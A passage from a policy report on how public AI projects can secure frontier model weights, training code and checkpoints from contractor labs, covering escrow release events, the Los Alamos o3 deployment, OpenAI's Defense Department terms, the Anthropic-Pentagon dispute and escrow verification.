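Trope's chief concern is control over how a model is used. A developer that runs its own model can enforce limits on customers' use, but a customer that can retrain the model may be able to remove them. Trope therefore reads the phrase about modifying behaviour as a warning to developers, especially because the department's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude, first made in September 2025, led to its break with Anthropic. He also expects developers to fear that the department will pass their models to competitors.

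For a public project, the purpose of the clause may be to pass the model to a competitor. The project should then state this openly, in line with the supplement's advice that officials explain "not only what the Government wants, but why". A project that directs development can also agree on limits on use at the outset and bind any successor to them. That would answer part of the lab's concern, though the lab would have to trust the project to enforce the limits.

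### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

At least one frontier lab's model has run on a government's own classified computer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine, and its planned work includes studies of how plutonium ages.

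A model cannot run on a computer without its weights and serving software, so both must have been on Venado, inside the government's network. This gives the laboratories some protection that an ordinary online customer lacks, because OpenAI could not stop the model by switching off its own servers. OpenAI might still have a contractual right to demand that the laboratory delete the files.

The announcement establishes only the first of the four uses, running the existing model. Fine-tuning might be technically possible, because Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and, by the earlier calculation, a full training checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 175 processors. But the laboratory would need OpenAI's permission and the weights in a form its staff could alter, and it mentions neither. It describes applying the model to scientific problems, such as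 analysing diagnostic data and improving the design of experiments.

Resuming o3's training or building its successor would require most of the other parts of a frontier model, and there is no sign that OpenAI supplied them. Los Alamos calls the arrangement a partnership and hopes it will be a framework for more cooperation between government and industry. The Venado arrangement shows that a leading AI company will let its weights run on a computer it does not own, under the security of a nuclear weapons laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would hand over everything the government needs to develop models without it.

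### Making the public copy the working copy

OpenAI trained o3 before bringing it to Los Alamos, but a public project could have its contractor lab do the training on computers that the project owns. Every checkpoint, log and version of the code would then be on the project's disks as soon as the lab's staff saved it. The project would not have to press the lab for deliveries or risk holding an out-of-date deposit, because it would have the same files that the lab was using. A successor would also inherit the processors that the checkpoint was already laid out for, so it would not have to re-divide the checkpoint's fragments for a new cluster.

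The project would have to buy or lease thousands of processors, which would cost far more than storing a copy. It would also have to prevent labs from keeping material elsewhere. A lab might try out ideas on its own computers and bring over only the finished code, leaving behind the logs of failed attempts. It might also keep its graders on its own servers and let the training run call them over a network. The contract should therefore require all the project's work to be done on the project's machines, or at least require the lab to copy in anything the run depends on. The project would still need a licence to use the files.

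US national laboratories show how such a contract can work. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos and hires an outside organisation to run it. The standard data clause in the department's laboratory contracts gives the government ownership of technical data and software first produced under the contract. The government can order delivery at any time during the work or when the contract ends, and the contractor must leave a copy at the site. The government has narrower rights to privately developed data and software, so the clause would not make o3 public property just because it ran on Venado.

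Los Alamos has changed managers twice under this system. The University of California ran it until 2006, a company called Los Alamos National Security took over until 2018, and Triad National Security has run it since. Most of the staff stayed on under the new manager, so the laboratory also kept the know-how that nobody had written down. To get the same result, an AI project would have to organise its lab as a separate unit whose employees could move to a new contractor. A frontier company would probably resist that more strongly than handing over files, because its researchers also work on its commercial models.

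Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran a global network of communications satellites until it was privatised in 2001, might be a more acceptable model for an international project. Under Article 17 of its 1971 Operating Agreement, contractors kept ownership of the inventions and technical information from research and development that Intelsat paid for, but Intelsat had to secure the right to see all of it without further payment. It could pass the information to its members and to others in member countries, who could use it free of charge for the Intelsat system. To use it for any other purpose, they had to agree on fair and reasonable terms with the owner.

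The article also covered knowledge that a contractor already had and used directly in the work. Intelsat was to obtain rights to this knowledge on fair and reasonable terms, to the extent that the contractor could grant them and Intelsat needed them to use the new material. A similar clause for AI would be a sensible way to fill the gaps in "Swiss cheese" rights, because a lab would be paid for its existing pipeline and could not use it to block a successor. But "fair and reasonable" leaves the price open, so an AI project would want to set a price or a method of arbitration before it depended on the lab.

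A government could also compel labs to hand over their material, without any contract. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Energy Department. Developers would have to provide, on request, any material needed for the programme, which could include a model's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. Those who did not comply could not deploy their models and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

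The bill's list comes closer to what a successor needs than the supplement's definition of model data. But the bill's purpose is to find out whether models are dangerous, and the department could ask only for what it needed to do that. The bill would not give the government a licence to run a model as a public service or to pass the files to another company for further training, so a public project that obtained its contractor's weights this way would still have to negotiate for the right to use them.

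## The case for buying a service and holding no copy

Under a service contract, the lab runs the model and the public project pays to use it. Most customers of frontier labs buy AI this way, and the labs and their trade associations want governments to do the same. They argue that demanding copies threatens a company's main assets, weakens the safeguards on its models and drives away good bidders.

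### What a lab gives up with a copy

A frontier lab spends heavily on training a model, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who obtains them can offer the same service without paying for the research or training, so the lab's income depends on keeping them to itself. Its training methods may be worth even more, because a rival could also use them to build later models.

A lab will therefore charge for the risk of handing over a copy. Suppose it expects to earn $20 billion from a family of models and thinks that delivering the weights and code to a client adds a 3% chance that a competitor will obtain them and halve those earnings. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $300 million. In the earlier example of a project hoping to save money through competition, the extra rights were worth at most $200 million, so the two sides would not reach a deal. The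 lab would ask for less if the project's model had little in common with its commercial products.

A lab that runs its own model can also keep correcting it. It can withdraw a faulty version, improve the filters that screen requests, and notice misuse. A customer with its own copy decides whether to install updates.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department

OpenAI made this kind of control central to its 2026 agreement to supply models for the US Defense Department's classified networks. It describes the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field. OpenAI keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that help it check for forbidden uses). OpenAI engineers with security clearances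 help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers also take part.

The company says this protects its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions better than a written usage policy would. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist, gives some support to that view in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, noting that a contractor's legal remedies usually arrive long after the disputed use, whereas a technical block can prevent it. But the contract also allows use for "all lawful purposes", and Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful request.

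The same control leaves the customer dependent on the vendor. OpenAI writes that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and its account does not mention any copy of the model that the Defense Department could keep using. OpenAI does not always insist on these conditions, since its o3 model ran on Los Alamos's own computer. A public project could therefore ask for more than the Defense Department got.

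### The default for commercial software

US defence rules favour the labs' position when the government buys something they already sell. Under *Part 227*, officials acquire commercial software under the licence the vendor customarily offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet the users' needs. "Commercial" covers software that people regularly use for non-government purposes and that the vendor has sold, licensed or offered to the public. The term can also cover a product that needs only minor changes to suit the government.

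The rule makes sense for a word processor because the vendor has already paid to develop it, other customers have tested it, and the government gets a low price by accepting the same terms as everyone else. For a leading lab's model, the public licence usually covers access through the lab's servers or a cloud provider's, so by default the government doesn't receive the weights.

A service contract may also limit what the customer can do with the model's answers. OpenAI's terms for government buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or, with some exceptions, to use its output to develop competing models. A successor that wanted to train a new model on the old one's answers might need OpenAI's permission.

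Officials can still negotiate. If a project needs to retrain a model, or keep it running after the vendor leaves, they can argue that the ordinary licence does not meet that need, but the vendor can refuse.

### Prototype agreements and what the labs promised

The Defense Department made its first large deals with the frontier labs outside the normal procurement rules. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* lists OpenAI's 2025 award as a prototype "other transaction", which carries no automatic data rights. Tillipman explains that dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies also exist only to the extent the parties negotiate them.

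The standard disputes clause in ordinary federal contracts, Trope notes, requires the contractor to keep working until the two sides resolve their dispute. In an other transaction, the contractor has that duty only if the parties write it into the agreement. Without it, a service customer with no copy of the model could lose access as soon as a dispute begins.

A buyer could use this freedom to ask for weights, but it would need to offer something in return. The department announced OpenAI's award at $200 million but had legally committed only about $2 million, according to HigherGov's record, last updated in March 2026. No leading lab is likely to part with its weights for that amount. The US Energy Department also leaves the matter open. Its sample *Genesis Mission Funding Agreement*, written for its programme on AI in science, defers the allocation of intellectual property to a separate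 project agreement.

The Intercept, a news outlet, sued for details of the Defense Department's agreements with AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The labs agreed to build prototypes, provide access to their best models, brief officials on likely advances, forecast risks and take part in simulated crises. Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI places engineers within the military.

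Apart from the prototypes, the labs mostly promised access, advice and labour. The Intercept reports no term that gives the department weights, training code or ownership of a model. Such a term could still exist, because the government blacked out the descriptions of deliverables it added later.

One deliverable, "OpenAI Mission Models", comes closer to a model made for a public client. A version of OpenAI's contract calls for testing and refining these models, which it defines as designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI and the department, this wording came from a draft and is not in the final contract. The February version has the same heading, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. The public therefore cannot tell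 whether the department could keep a mission model if it stopped using OpenAI.

### Industry objections on price and bidding

Industry has made its fullest objections in a dispute with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies. The first draft of GSA's AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said the government would own any "custom developments", including models a contractor fine-tuned for it. The contractor would keep its base models but would need permission to use the custom work for anyone else.

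The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that the proposed clause might give the government ownership of improvements built on a company's existing technology. The Chamber expected such terms to discourage investment and keep commercial AI providers out of the federal market. It also argued that departures from commercial practice would push the government towards specialised products that cost more and might do less. It added that a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" could amount to claiming government purpose rights in systems that companies had developed entirely with their own money.

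GSA revised the draft, but the software industry still objected. BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, set out its objections in *Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026). It said that in normal commercial practice the contractor generally owns even custom work, and the customer gets a licence to use it for the length of the contract. It added that companies might respond to government ownership by building separate government versions and updating them less often. BSA also argued that a company that improves fraud detection for all its customers, and makes small adjustments for a government client, should not lose the right to sell that feature elsewhere.

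Both groups represent sellers, and the Chamber gives no estimate of how much prices would rise. But their worry about mixed ownership is reasonable for AI models, because a fine-tuned model still contains most of what the lab's base model learned. A lab might well decline a contract that left ownership of its base model in doubt. A public project can reduce that risk by asking for a licence to use the base model for its own work and leaving ownership with the lab.

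Ownership alone would not have helped a successor much. GSA's draft required contractors to delete custom developments from their systems when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. It did not expressly require them to deliver a copy first, so the only copy of a model the government owned could have been deleted.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA broadened its definition of "background data" to include intellectual property that predates the contract or was developed independently of it. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. This lets an agency stop using a bad model but does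 not help it keep access to one it still wants.

### The free-market objection

A broader objection is that governments should not control AI models at all. Companies that risk their own money have strong reasons to look for better methods and drop those that fail. A government with its own model may keep paying for it after better ones appear, or steer public work towards it to justify the expense. Private control can also limit the state's power. For example, the Defense Department cannot secretly switch off the safety stack while OpenAI runs it.

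Others find private control more troubling. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, see the dispute with Anthropic as a reminder of Silicon Valley's "outsized role in shaping the conduct of war" and trace the military's dependence on AI companies to decades of privatisation. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts, rather than officials or companies using contracts, should decide questions such as domestic surveillance.

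The market argument is also weaker when a public project is locked in to one lab, because giving a successor the code and data would restore competition.

### Switching suppliers

An ordinary customer can often protect itself by having several suppliers. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Defense Department signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection AI (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026). The department planned to offer their products through one internal portal, GenAI.mil, where it could then move work between models without needing any company's code.

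Many companies have been willing to work with the Pentagon on AI for some time. Google chose not to seek further contracts for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Even so, Trope quotes the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as saying in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project. Far fewer companies can train a frontier model, however, and some of the seven suppliers of 2026 are better known for chips or cloud computing.

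A customer can switch more easily if it keeps its own data and evaluations and can test the replacement before it loses the old model. In its first draft, GSA asked vendors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. It also required tools for exporting the government's data in open formats. The Chamber replied that a full export could be a large migration project and might force companies to reveal trade secrets. Even a customer that doesn't want the weights may therefore have to negotiate for terms that let it switch.

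The evidence on how well the Defense Department's switch worked is mixed. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude and that it was still struggling to remove the model from critical systems, but the reports they link to for those struggles date from March. The October report that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools is better evidence that it removed Claude, though it does not show whether the replacements are as good.

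Even if a public project can switch labs smoothly, it is assured of access only to some model, not to the one it paid to train. Suppose the project has spent three years and $6 billion on a model for medical research, trained on hospital records that commercial labs are not allowed to use and scored by graders that public scientists designed. If it leaves its lab without a copy, it can rent a general model the next day, but it would have to pay again for the training that made its own model useful. It might have to rebuild the data pipeline and the graders first.

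The Defense Department relies partly on being able to switch suppliers, but under its 2025 guidance on AI contracts it also seeks rights to modify the systems it buys. A public project could likewise buy commercial services for routine work and insist on escrow or custody for whatever it pays to develop. If its lab failed during a training run, a rented model could keep some services going while a successor lab prepared to resume the run from the deposited checkpoint.

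## Whether the material would be released when it is needed

A successor that hopes to resume an interrupted training run needs the checkpoint within days or weeks, before the lab's engineers take other jobs and while the processors are still reserved. An escrow deposit is little help if a dispute over its release lasts longer.

### Release events in ordinary software escrow

The usual release events fall into six groups. Escrow London's UK template covers some of them fully, some partly and others not at all.

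| Event | Effect under the template |
|---|---|
| Insolvency | Release, if the vendor cannot pay its debts, accepts a receiver or enters bankruptcy. If somebody else starts the bankruptcy case and the vendor resists, the case must last 60 days |
| End of support | Release, if the vendor closes down, or stops licensing or maintaining the product in material breach of the main contract |
| Material breach | Release only for a serious failure of support that the vendor does not repair within 10 business days of a written notice |
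| Change of control | Release only if the vendor transfers its intellectual property and the new owner does not offer similar escrow protection within 60 days |
| Expiry of a date | None |
| Termination by the customer | No release, and the customer can lose its claim to the deposit |

This list suits a customer whose vendor might disappear. A bankrupt vendor has little reason to fight over code it can no longer sell, and may have no staff left to do so. A public project is more likely to want to replace a lab that is solvent, still provides support and wants to keep the work. The lab may have missed its research targets, fallen behind its rivals or disagreed with the project over how the model may be used. The template does not allow release for any of these reasons.

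The change-of-control clause is also narrow. If an investor bought all the lab's shares, the same company would still hold the intellectual property, so the purchase would not count as a transfer. The project could then spend years working with a lab whose owner it would not have chosen.

Escrow agreements can include a date, but the ten years in the Department of Defense guidebook's example would be far too long for an AI model.

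### A contested release, day by day

Suppose the project complains that its lab has stopped supporting a model properly, and the lab replies that it is doing everything the contract requires. The timetable below uses the periods in Escrow London's template. The template sets no deadline for the arbitrator and requires the agent only to act "promptly", so the timetable assumes that the arbitrator takes 30 business days to decide and the agent takes five to deliver. It also assumes that messages arrive on the day they are sent.

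| Business day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The project gives the lab written notice of the failure |
| 10 | The lab's time to repair it runs out. The project sends the agent a notarised declaration, and the agent emails a copy to the lab |
| 20 | The lab objects on the last day allowed. The project asks for arbitration at once |
| 30 | Both sides' written arguments are due |
| 60 | The arbitrator decides for the project |
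| 65 | The agent delivers the deposit |

The total is 65 business days, or 13 weeks, about as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier example. If the project had used all 30 business days allowed for requesting arbitration, it would have waited 19 weeks. Even if the lab had not objected, the agent could have taken until day 30 to deliver.

A delay of this length is expensive if the project has already reserved computing power for the successor. At $3 an hour each, 10,000 idle processors would cost about $66 million over 13 weeks.

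Objecting is cheap by comparison. The project must list the circumstances of the failure in its declaration, but the lab can block the release with a certificate from one of its officials stating that the failure did not happen or that the lab has repaired it. The agent has no duty to check whether the certificate is true. If the lab loses, it pays the arbitrator's fees and its own lawyers, which is little compared with the value of keeping its training methods from a competitor for another three months.

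Some of the template's rules speed up the process. The arbitrator works from documents, without a hearing, and decides only whether a release event existed when the lab objected. But a lab that missed the repair deadline could fix the problem just before objecting and argue that the event no longer existed. It could then let its support lapse again, and the project would have to start over.

The dispute could also end up in court. If anyone threatens to sue the escrow agent, the template allows the agent to bring all the parties before a judge and leave the deposit with the court's clerk. This protection is reasonable given the agent's fees, but it would leave the project with no timetable for getting the material.

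### What a customer keeps if the lab goes bankrupt

Escrow is best prepared for insolvency, and Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code gives the customer some further protection. Congress added it in 1988, after an appeals court allowed a bankrupt licensor to cut off its licensee's right to use a technology.

Under this section, a licensee whose contract the trustee rejects can either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood just before the bankruptcy case began. If it keeps them, it can go on using the technology for the rest of the contract and any extension it is entitled to, and can enforce an exclusive licence.

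The protection extends to agreements that supplement the licence, which is how lawyers usually describe an escrow agreement. The trustee must not interfere with the licensee's contractual right to obtain the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent. If the trustee holds material that the contract entitles the licensee to, the licensee can request it in writing. The licensee can make a similar request before the trustee decides whether to reject the contract, and the trustee must then either perform the contract or hand over the material the contract promises.

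However, the licensee cannot make the trustee carry out the rest of the contract, so it loses maintenance, updates and help from the staff. It must also keep paying all the royalties, and cannot deduct what the bankrupt company owes it. Suppose a project pays $150 million a year for a licence and $850 million for research and support. After rejection, it could stop paying for the research and support but would still owe the $150 million, even if losing its lab had cost it far more. If the contract set a single price for everything, the two sides would have to argue over how much of it was royalty.

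An AI project would face some further difficulties:

- The section protects licences to trade secrets, patents and copyrights. A project that has only bought access to a service may have no such licence to keep.
- Nobody has settled whether copyright protects weights, since an algorithm sets them. A lab would probably claim them as trade secrets, and the contract should describe them that way too.
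- The rights are frozen at the start of the case, so a model that the trustee's staff finish afterwards may fall outside them.
- The section is part of US law. A lab based elsewhere would go through another country's insolvency system, which may give licensees less protection.

Bankruptcy law can also make a release event hard to enforce. US courts generally disregard clauses that end or change a contract just because one party files for bankruptcy, so a trustee might contest a release triggered only by the filing. A project is safer if it receives its licence at signing, as the EscrowTech article advised, and if the lab's failure to do the work is a separate release event.

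### ICANN's measurable triggers

ICANN avoids much of this argument in its domain-name escrow by using measurable triggers. Its standard agreement with registry operators, the companies that run domains such as .com, sets emergency thresholds for the main functions. Over a week, the threshold is a total of four hours of downtime for the servers that direct users to the domain's websites, and 24 hours for either the system through which companies register names or the public directory of who holds them. ICANN checks with its own probes, so it doesn't have to rely on the operator's word.

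Once a registry reaches a threshold, ICANN may appoint an emergency operator. The registry's escrow agent must make the deposits available within 24 hours of ICANN's notice. The deposits should be recent, since registries update them daily and submit a full copy every Sunday. Unlike Escrow London's template, the agreement does not give the registry a period in which to block the release by filing a certificate.

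The agent must also release the data if the registry agreement expires or ICANN terminates it, if the operator becomes insolvent, or if deposits go missing or fail their checks and the operator does not fix this within days. ICANN can therefore replace a solvent operator over its objections. The operator has some protection, since it can return after an emergency if it shows it can run the registry reliably.

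ICANN first activated the emergency system in December 2017, when it moved .wed, a domain for wedding websites, to a standby operator, the British registry Nominet. Because .wed was a very small registry, the transfer is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a large one.

A public project could apply thresholds like ICANN's to a model already in service by sending it test questions every few minutes and counting the hours without an answer. Research progress is harder to measure, because a training run can keep its processors busy for weeks without producing a better model. ICANN also has the advantage of writing the same agreement for hundreds of operators, none of which could easily insist on a weaker version, whereas a frontier lab with several other customers could.

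### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows what a government can do when it has no agreed way to take over a supplier's work. The main account of the facts is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal, officials asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

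On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department or anyone affiliated with the department. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. That law, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to give priority to national defence contracts.

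Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth ordered the designation the same day, even though the department still needed Anthropic's product, and announced that the company would keep supplying it for up to six months.

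Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She ruled for the company again on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also held that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

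The appeals court in Washington, however, declined in April to suspend the other designation and ruled for the government, two to one, on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The ruling allowed the department to continue removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work.

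On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. By then the dispute had been in court for more than eight months.

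The phase-out moved faster than the lawsuits but took longer than the 180 days allowed in an internal memorandum of 5 March. Vincent reported that work on Maven, the military's system for analysing intelligence, had moved to other models months before September.

#### Who controlled the running model

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found from undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" its government Claude models once it had supplied them to the department or a main contractor. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts. Michael, the under secretary, had warned that Anthropic might disable the model during a military operation, but the government later dropped that argument.

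The department and its contractors therefore had something close to custody for the first of the four uses, running the existing model, which gave them time to replace it. They did not first need an escrow agent to release anything or a court to rule in their favor.

The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might supply a deliberately corrupted update. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic had to train a new one to replace it, so the department could have kept the old version. But the old version would have fallen behind, and there is no sign in the court's account that the department had the code or data to train a new one. Custody of the weights protected the department against a sudden loss of service but left it dependent on Anthropic for improvements.

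Ordinary escrow would not have helped the department, because Anthropic was solvent, still supported Claude, and was willing to continue on its existing terms. The department itself withdrew, and under a contract like Escrow London's template, it could have lost its claim to any deposited material by doing so.

#### Who decided the permitted uses

The dispute was about legal permission. Anthropic restricted the use of its government models only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, whereas OpenAI's later agreement included a safety stack. The department could have used Claude for a forbidden purpose, but it wanted the legal right to do so. A full set of checkpoints and training code would not have given it that right, because the licence could have carried the same two restrictions.

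But custody would have changed the bargaining. A customer that can train its own next model has less reason to accept a supplier's restrictions or to threaten the supplier. People who value those restrictions may see this as a drawback, unless the project binds its successors to agreed limits, as suggested earlier.

### Compulsion by the government or a court

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government might not need release events, because it could order a lab to cooperate. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. That did not happen, and the department blacklisted the company instead. Judge Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security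 and the other as a danger to it.

Hegseth was demanding a service without restrictions, which a company can provide without giving up a copy of its weights and training code. His threat therefore leaves open whether the act could make a lab hand them over. An order to deliver the files would also do little to secure the willing help of the engineers who understand them. An international project would have no such power of its own, and one of its members might use that power to claim the lab's time for national work.

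A project could instead sue its lab for breaking a promise to deliver, but the Department of Defense guidebook warns that the department cannot force a company to perform a contract, even after the company has agreed to sell its data. It says there is "no case precedent" in which the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most contract disputes with the US government, has ordered a contractor to deliver technical data or software under a defence contract. The guidebook also says that companies may choose whether to make a contract, but it mentions the Defense Production Act and eminent domain (the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation) as exceptions.

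The lack of a precedent does not prove that every court would refuse. There may be none because contractors usually deliver or settle before a judge has to decide. A project outside the US defence system could also choose a different court or an arbitrator. But a project should not count on getting an order in time to save a training run. Damages would be a poor substitute, because money cannot recover a research programme's logs if only the lab has kept them.

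This is the best argument for having the material outside the lab before any dispute begins. The guidebook quotes the proverb "a bird in hand is worth two in the bush" when advising officials on whether to rely on old options and ordering rights. An escrow deposit is somewhere in between, because the lab cannot withhold what it has already deposited but can still delay the release if the agreement lets it object.

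### Draft release events for a public project

A public project needs release events that can apply even while the lab is solvent and that are hard to dispute. It also has to persuade the lab to sign, so each event must be hard for the project to trigger unfairly. The figures below are starting points for negotiation.

| Release event | How the project could abuse it | How the lab could abuse it | Safeguard |
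|---|---|---|---|
| The lab becomes insolvent or stops work | Withhold payments until the lab fails | Move the technology to a sister company first | The event does not count while the project owes undisputed bills, and sister companies sign the agreement too |
| The model is down for 24 hours in a week, or training stops for 14 days | Withhold computers or data | Run a token job so that training never quite stops | An independent monitor measures completed work and excludes delays the project caused |
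| The lab misses a scheduled deposit, or one fails its checks, and does not correct this in seven days | Keep adding stricter checks | Send files that pass but leave out something important | The parties fix the checks at signing and allow surprise audits |
| The model misses its agreed scores in two successive evaluations | Choose tests that no model could pass | Train the model on the test questions | An outside evaluator keeps the questions secret and tries them on rival models |
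| A new owner takes control of the lab | Treat an ordinary investment as a takeover | Let a buyer hire the key staff and license the technology without buying shares | The contract defines control by votes and named staff, and gives the new owner 30 days to accept its terms |
| Two years pass after the lab finishes a model | Put off paying for earlier access | Delay declaring the model finished | The period starts when the project first uses the model |
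| The project ends the contract on 90 days' notice | Collect the lab's methods, then dismiss it | Stop cooperating during the notice period | The project pays an exit fee, and holds back part of it until the handover is complete |

Termination by the project is the most important release condition because nobody has to prove that the lab did anything wrong. It is also the condition that labs will resist most. An exit fee would discourage a project from hiring a lab merely to obtain its methods. If the fee were $600 million in the first year and fell by $200 million a year, dismissing the lab early would be expensive, but the project could do so without a fee after three years. A lab with valuable older technology might ask for a higher fee or exclude some of that technology from the deposit.

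For events that require proof, the agent could release the material in two stages. It would hand over the weights and serving software within 24 hours of the project's notice, so services could continue. The lab would then have five business days to object to the release of the training material, and an arbitrator the parties chose at signing would have another ten business days to decide. With a day for delivery, the successor would have everything in 16 business days, compared with 65 in the earlier example.

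The first stage carries some risk for the lab, since the project might have given notice in bad faith. But the weights reveal less about the lab's methods than its code and logs do, and the project could post a bond to cover the damage if the arbitrator rejected its claim. A lab that objected without good reason could be made to pay for the time the successor's processors sat idle.

A disagreement over permitted uses should not be a release event. If it were, a project could demand something it knew the lab would refuse and then claim the deposit. The project could still end the contract, pay the exit fee and bring in a successor, but the licence would hold the successor to the agreed limits. Under such a contract, the Defense Department could have kept Claude and had another company develop it further, but would still have needed Anthropic's agreement to use it for mass surveillance.

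## How often software and defence deposits prove complete

A quick release is of little use to a successor if the files it receives will not run. Escrow companies therefore sell tests of the material they store, but the cheaper tests can miss more problems.

### What each level of testing can miss

EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* describes a free check and five paid levels. In the free check, a technician makes sure that the files open, contain no viruses and do not need a password that the developer forgot to deposit.

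| Paid test | What the agent does | What it can miss | EscrowTech's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| File listing | Records each file's name, size, type and hash | Anything the developer never deposited | $295 a listing |
| Review of contents and dependencies | Reads the documentation, looks over the source code and notes which outside software it needs | Faults that appear only when somebody tries to build the program | $1,095 |
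| Full build | Follows the developer's instructions to turn the source code into a working program | An old version that builds perfectly | From $2,995 |
| Comparison with the live program | Builds the program and compares it with the one the customer is using | Whether a stranger could repair or improve it | Not listed |
| Working test | Sets up servers, loads the code and runs tests the customer has supplied | Any function the tests leave out | By quotation |

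A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. Comparing hashes can show that the file in the vault is the one the developer sent, but not that the developer sent the right file. EscrowTech uses two old types, MD5 and SHA1, for which an expert can construct two different files with the same hash. A project that distrusts its lab should ask for a newer type.

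Who does the build also matters. Escode's *Why Software Escrow Needs More Than Just Storage* (2025) distinguishes a build that the vendor demonstrates under supervision from one that the agent carries out alone. In a supervised build, the vendor's engineers may fill a gap in the instructions from memory, or use a tool already installed on their own machines, without anyone noticing. Escode also recommends regular drills in which the customer simulates the vendor's failure and tries to keep operating with the escrowed material.

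Full builds used to need an engineer each time, but Codekeeper's *Software verification* offers rebuilds by AI agents within hours for supported software. The vendor has to help only if the deposit falls short. Codekeeper also sells an "exit exercise", in which its specialists recover the software from the deposit alone, restore the data and test the customer's most important functions. EU rules require financial firms to test their exit plans for critical technology services, which gives some customers a legal reason to run such an exercise.

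### Iron Mountain's count

The most specific figures on failure come from Iron Mountain, a storage company that used to run an escrow business. Its *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76% of the deposits sent to the company for analysis were incomplete, that 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions, and that 92% of those it examined needed more input from the developer before they would compile.

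Iron Mountain compiled these figures itself, and it sold the tests that they make look necessary. It gives no date or sample size, though the figures must predate the sale of its escrow business to NCC Group. The deposits were not a random sample, because somebody had chosen to send each one for analysis. Customers may have ordered tests when they already distrusted a vendor, which would raise the failure rate. Or they may have tested only their most important software, whose vendors had taken more care, which would lower it.

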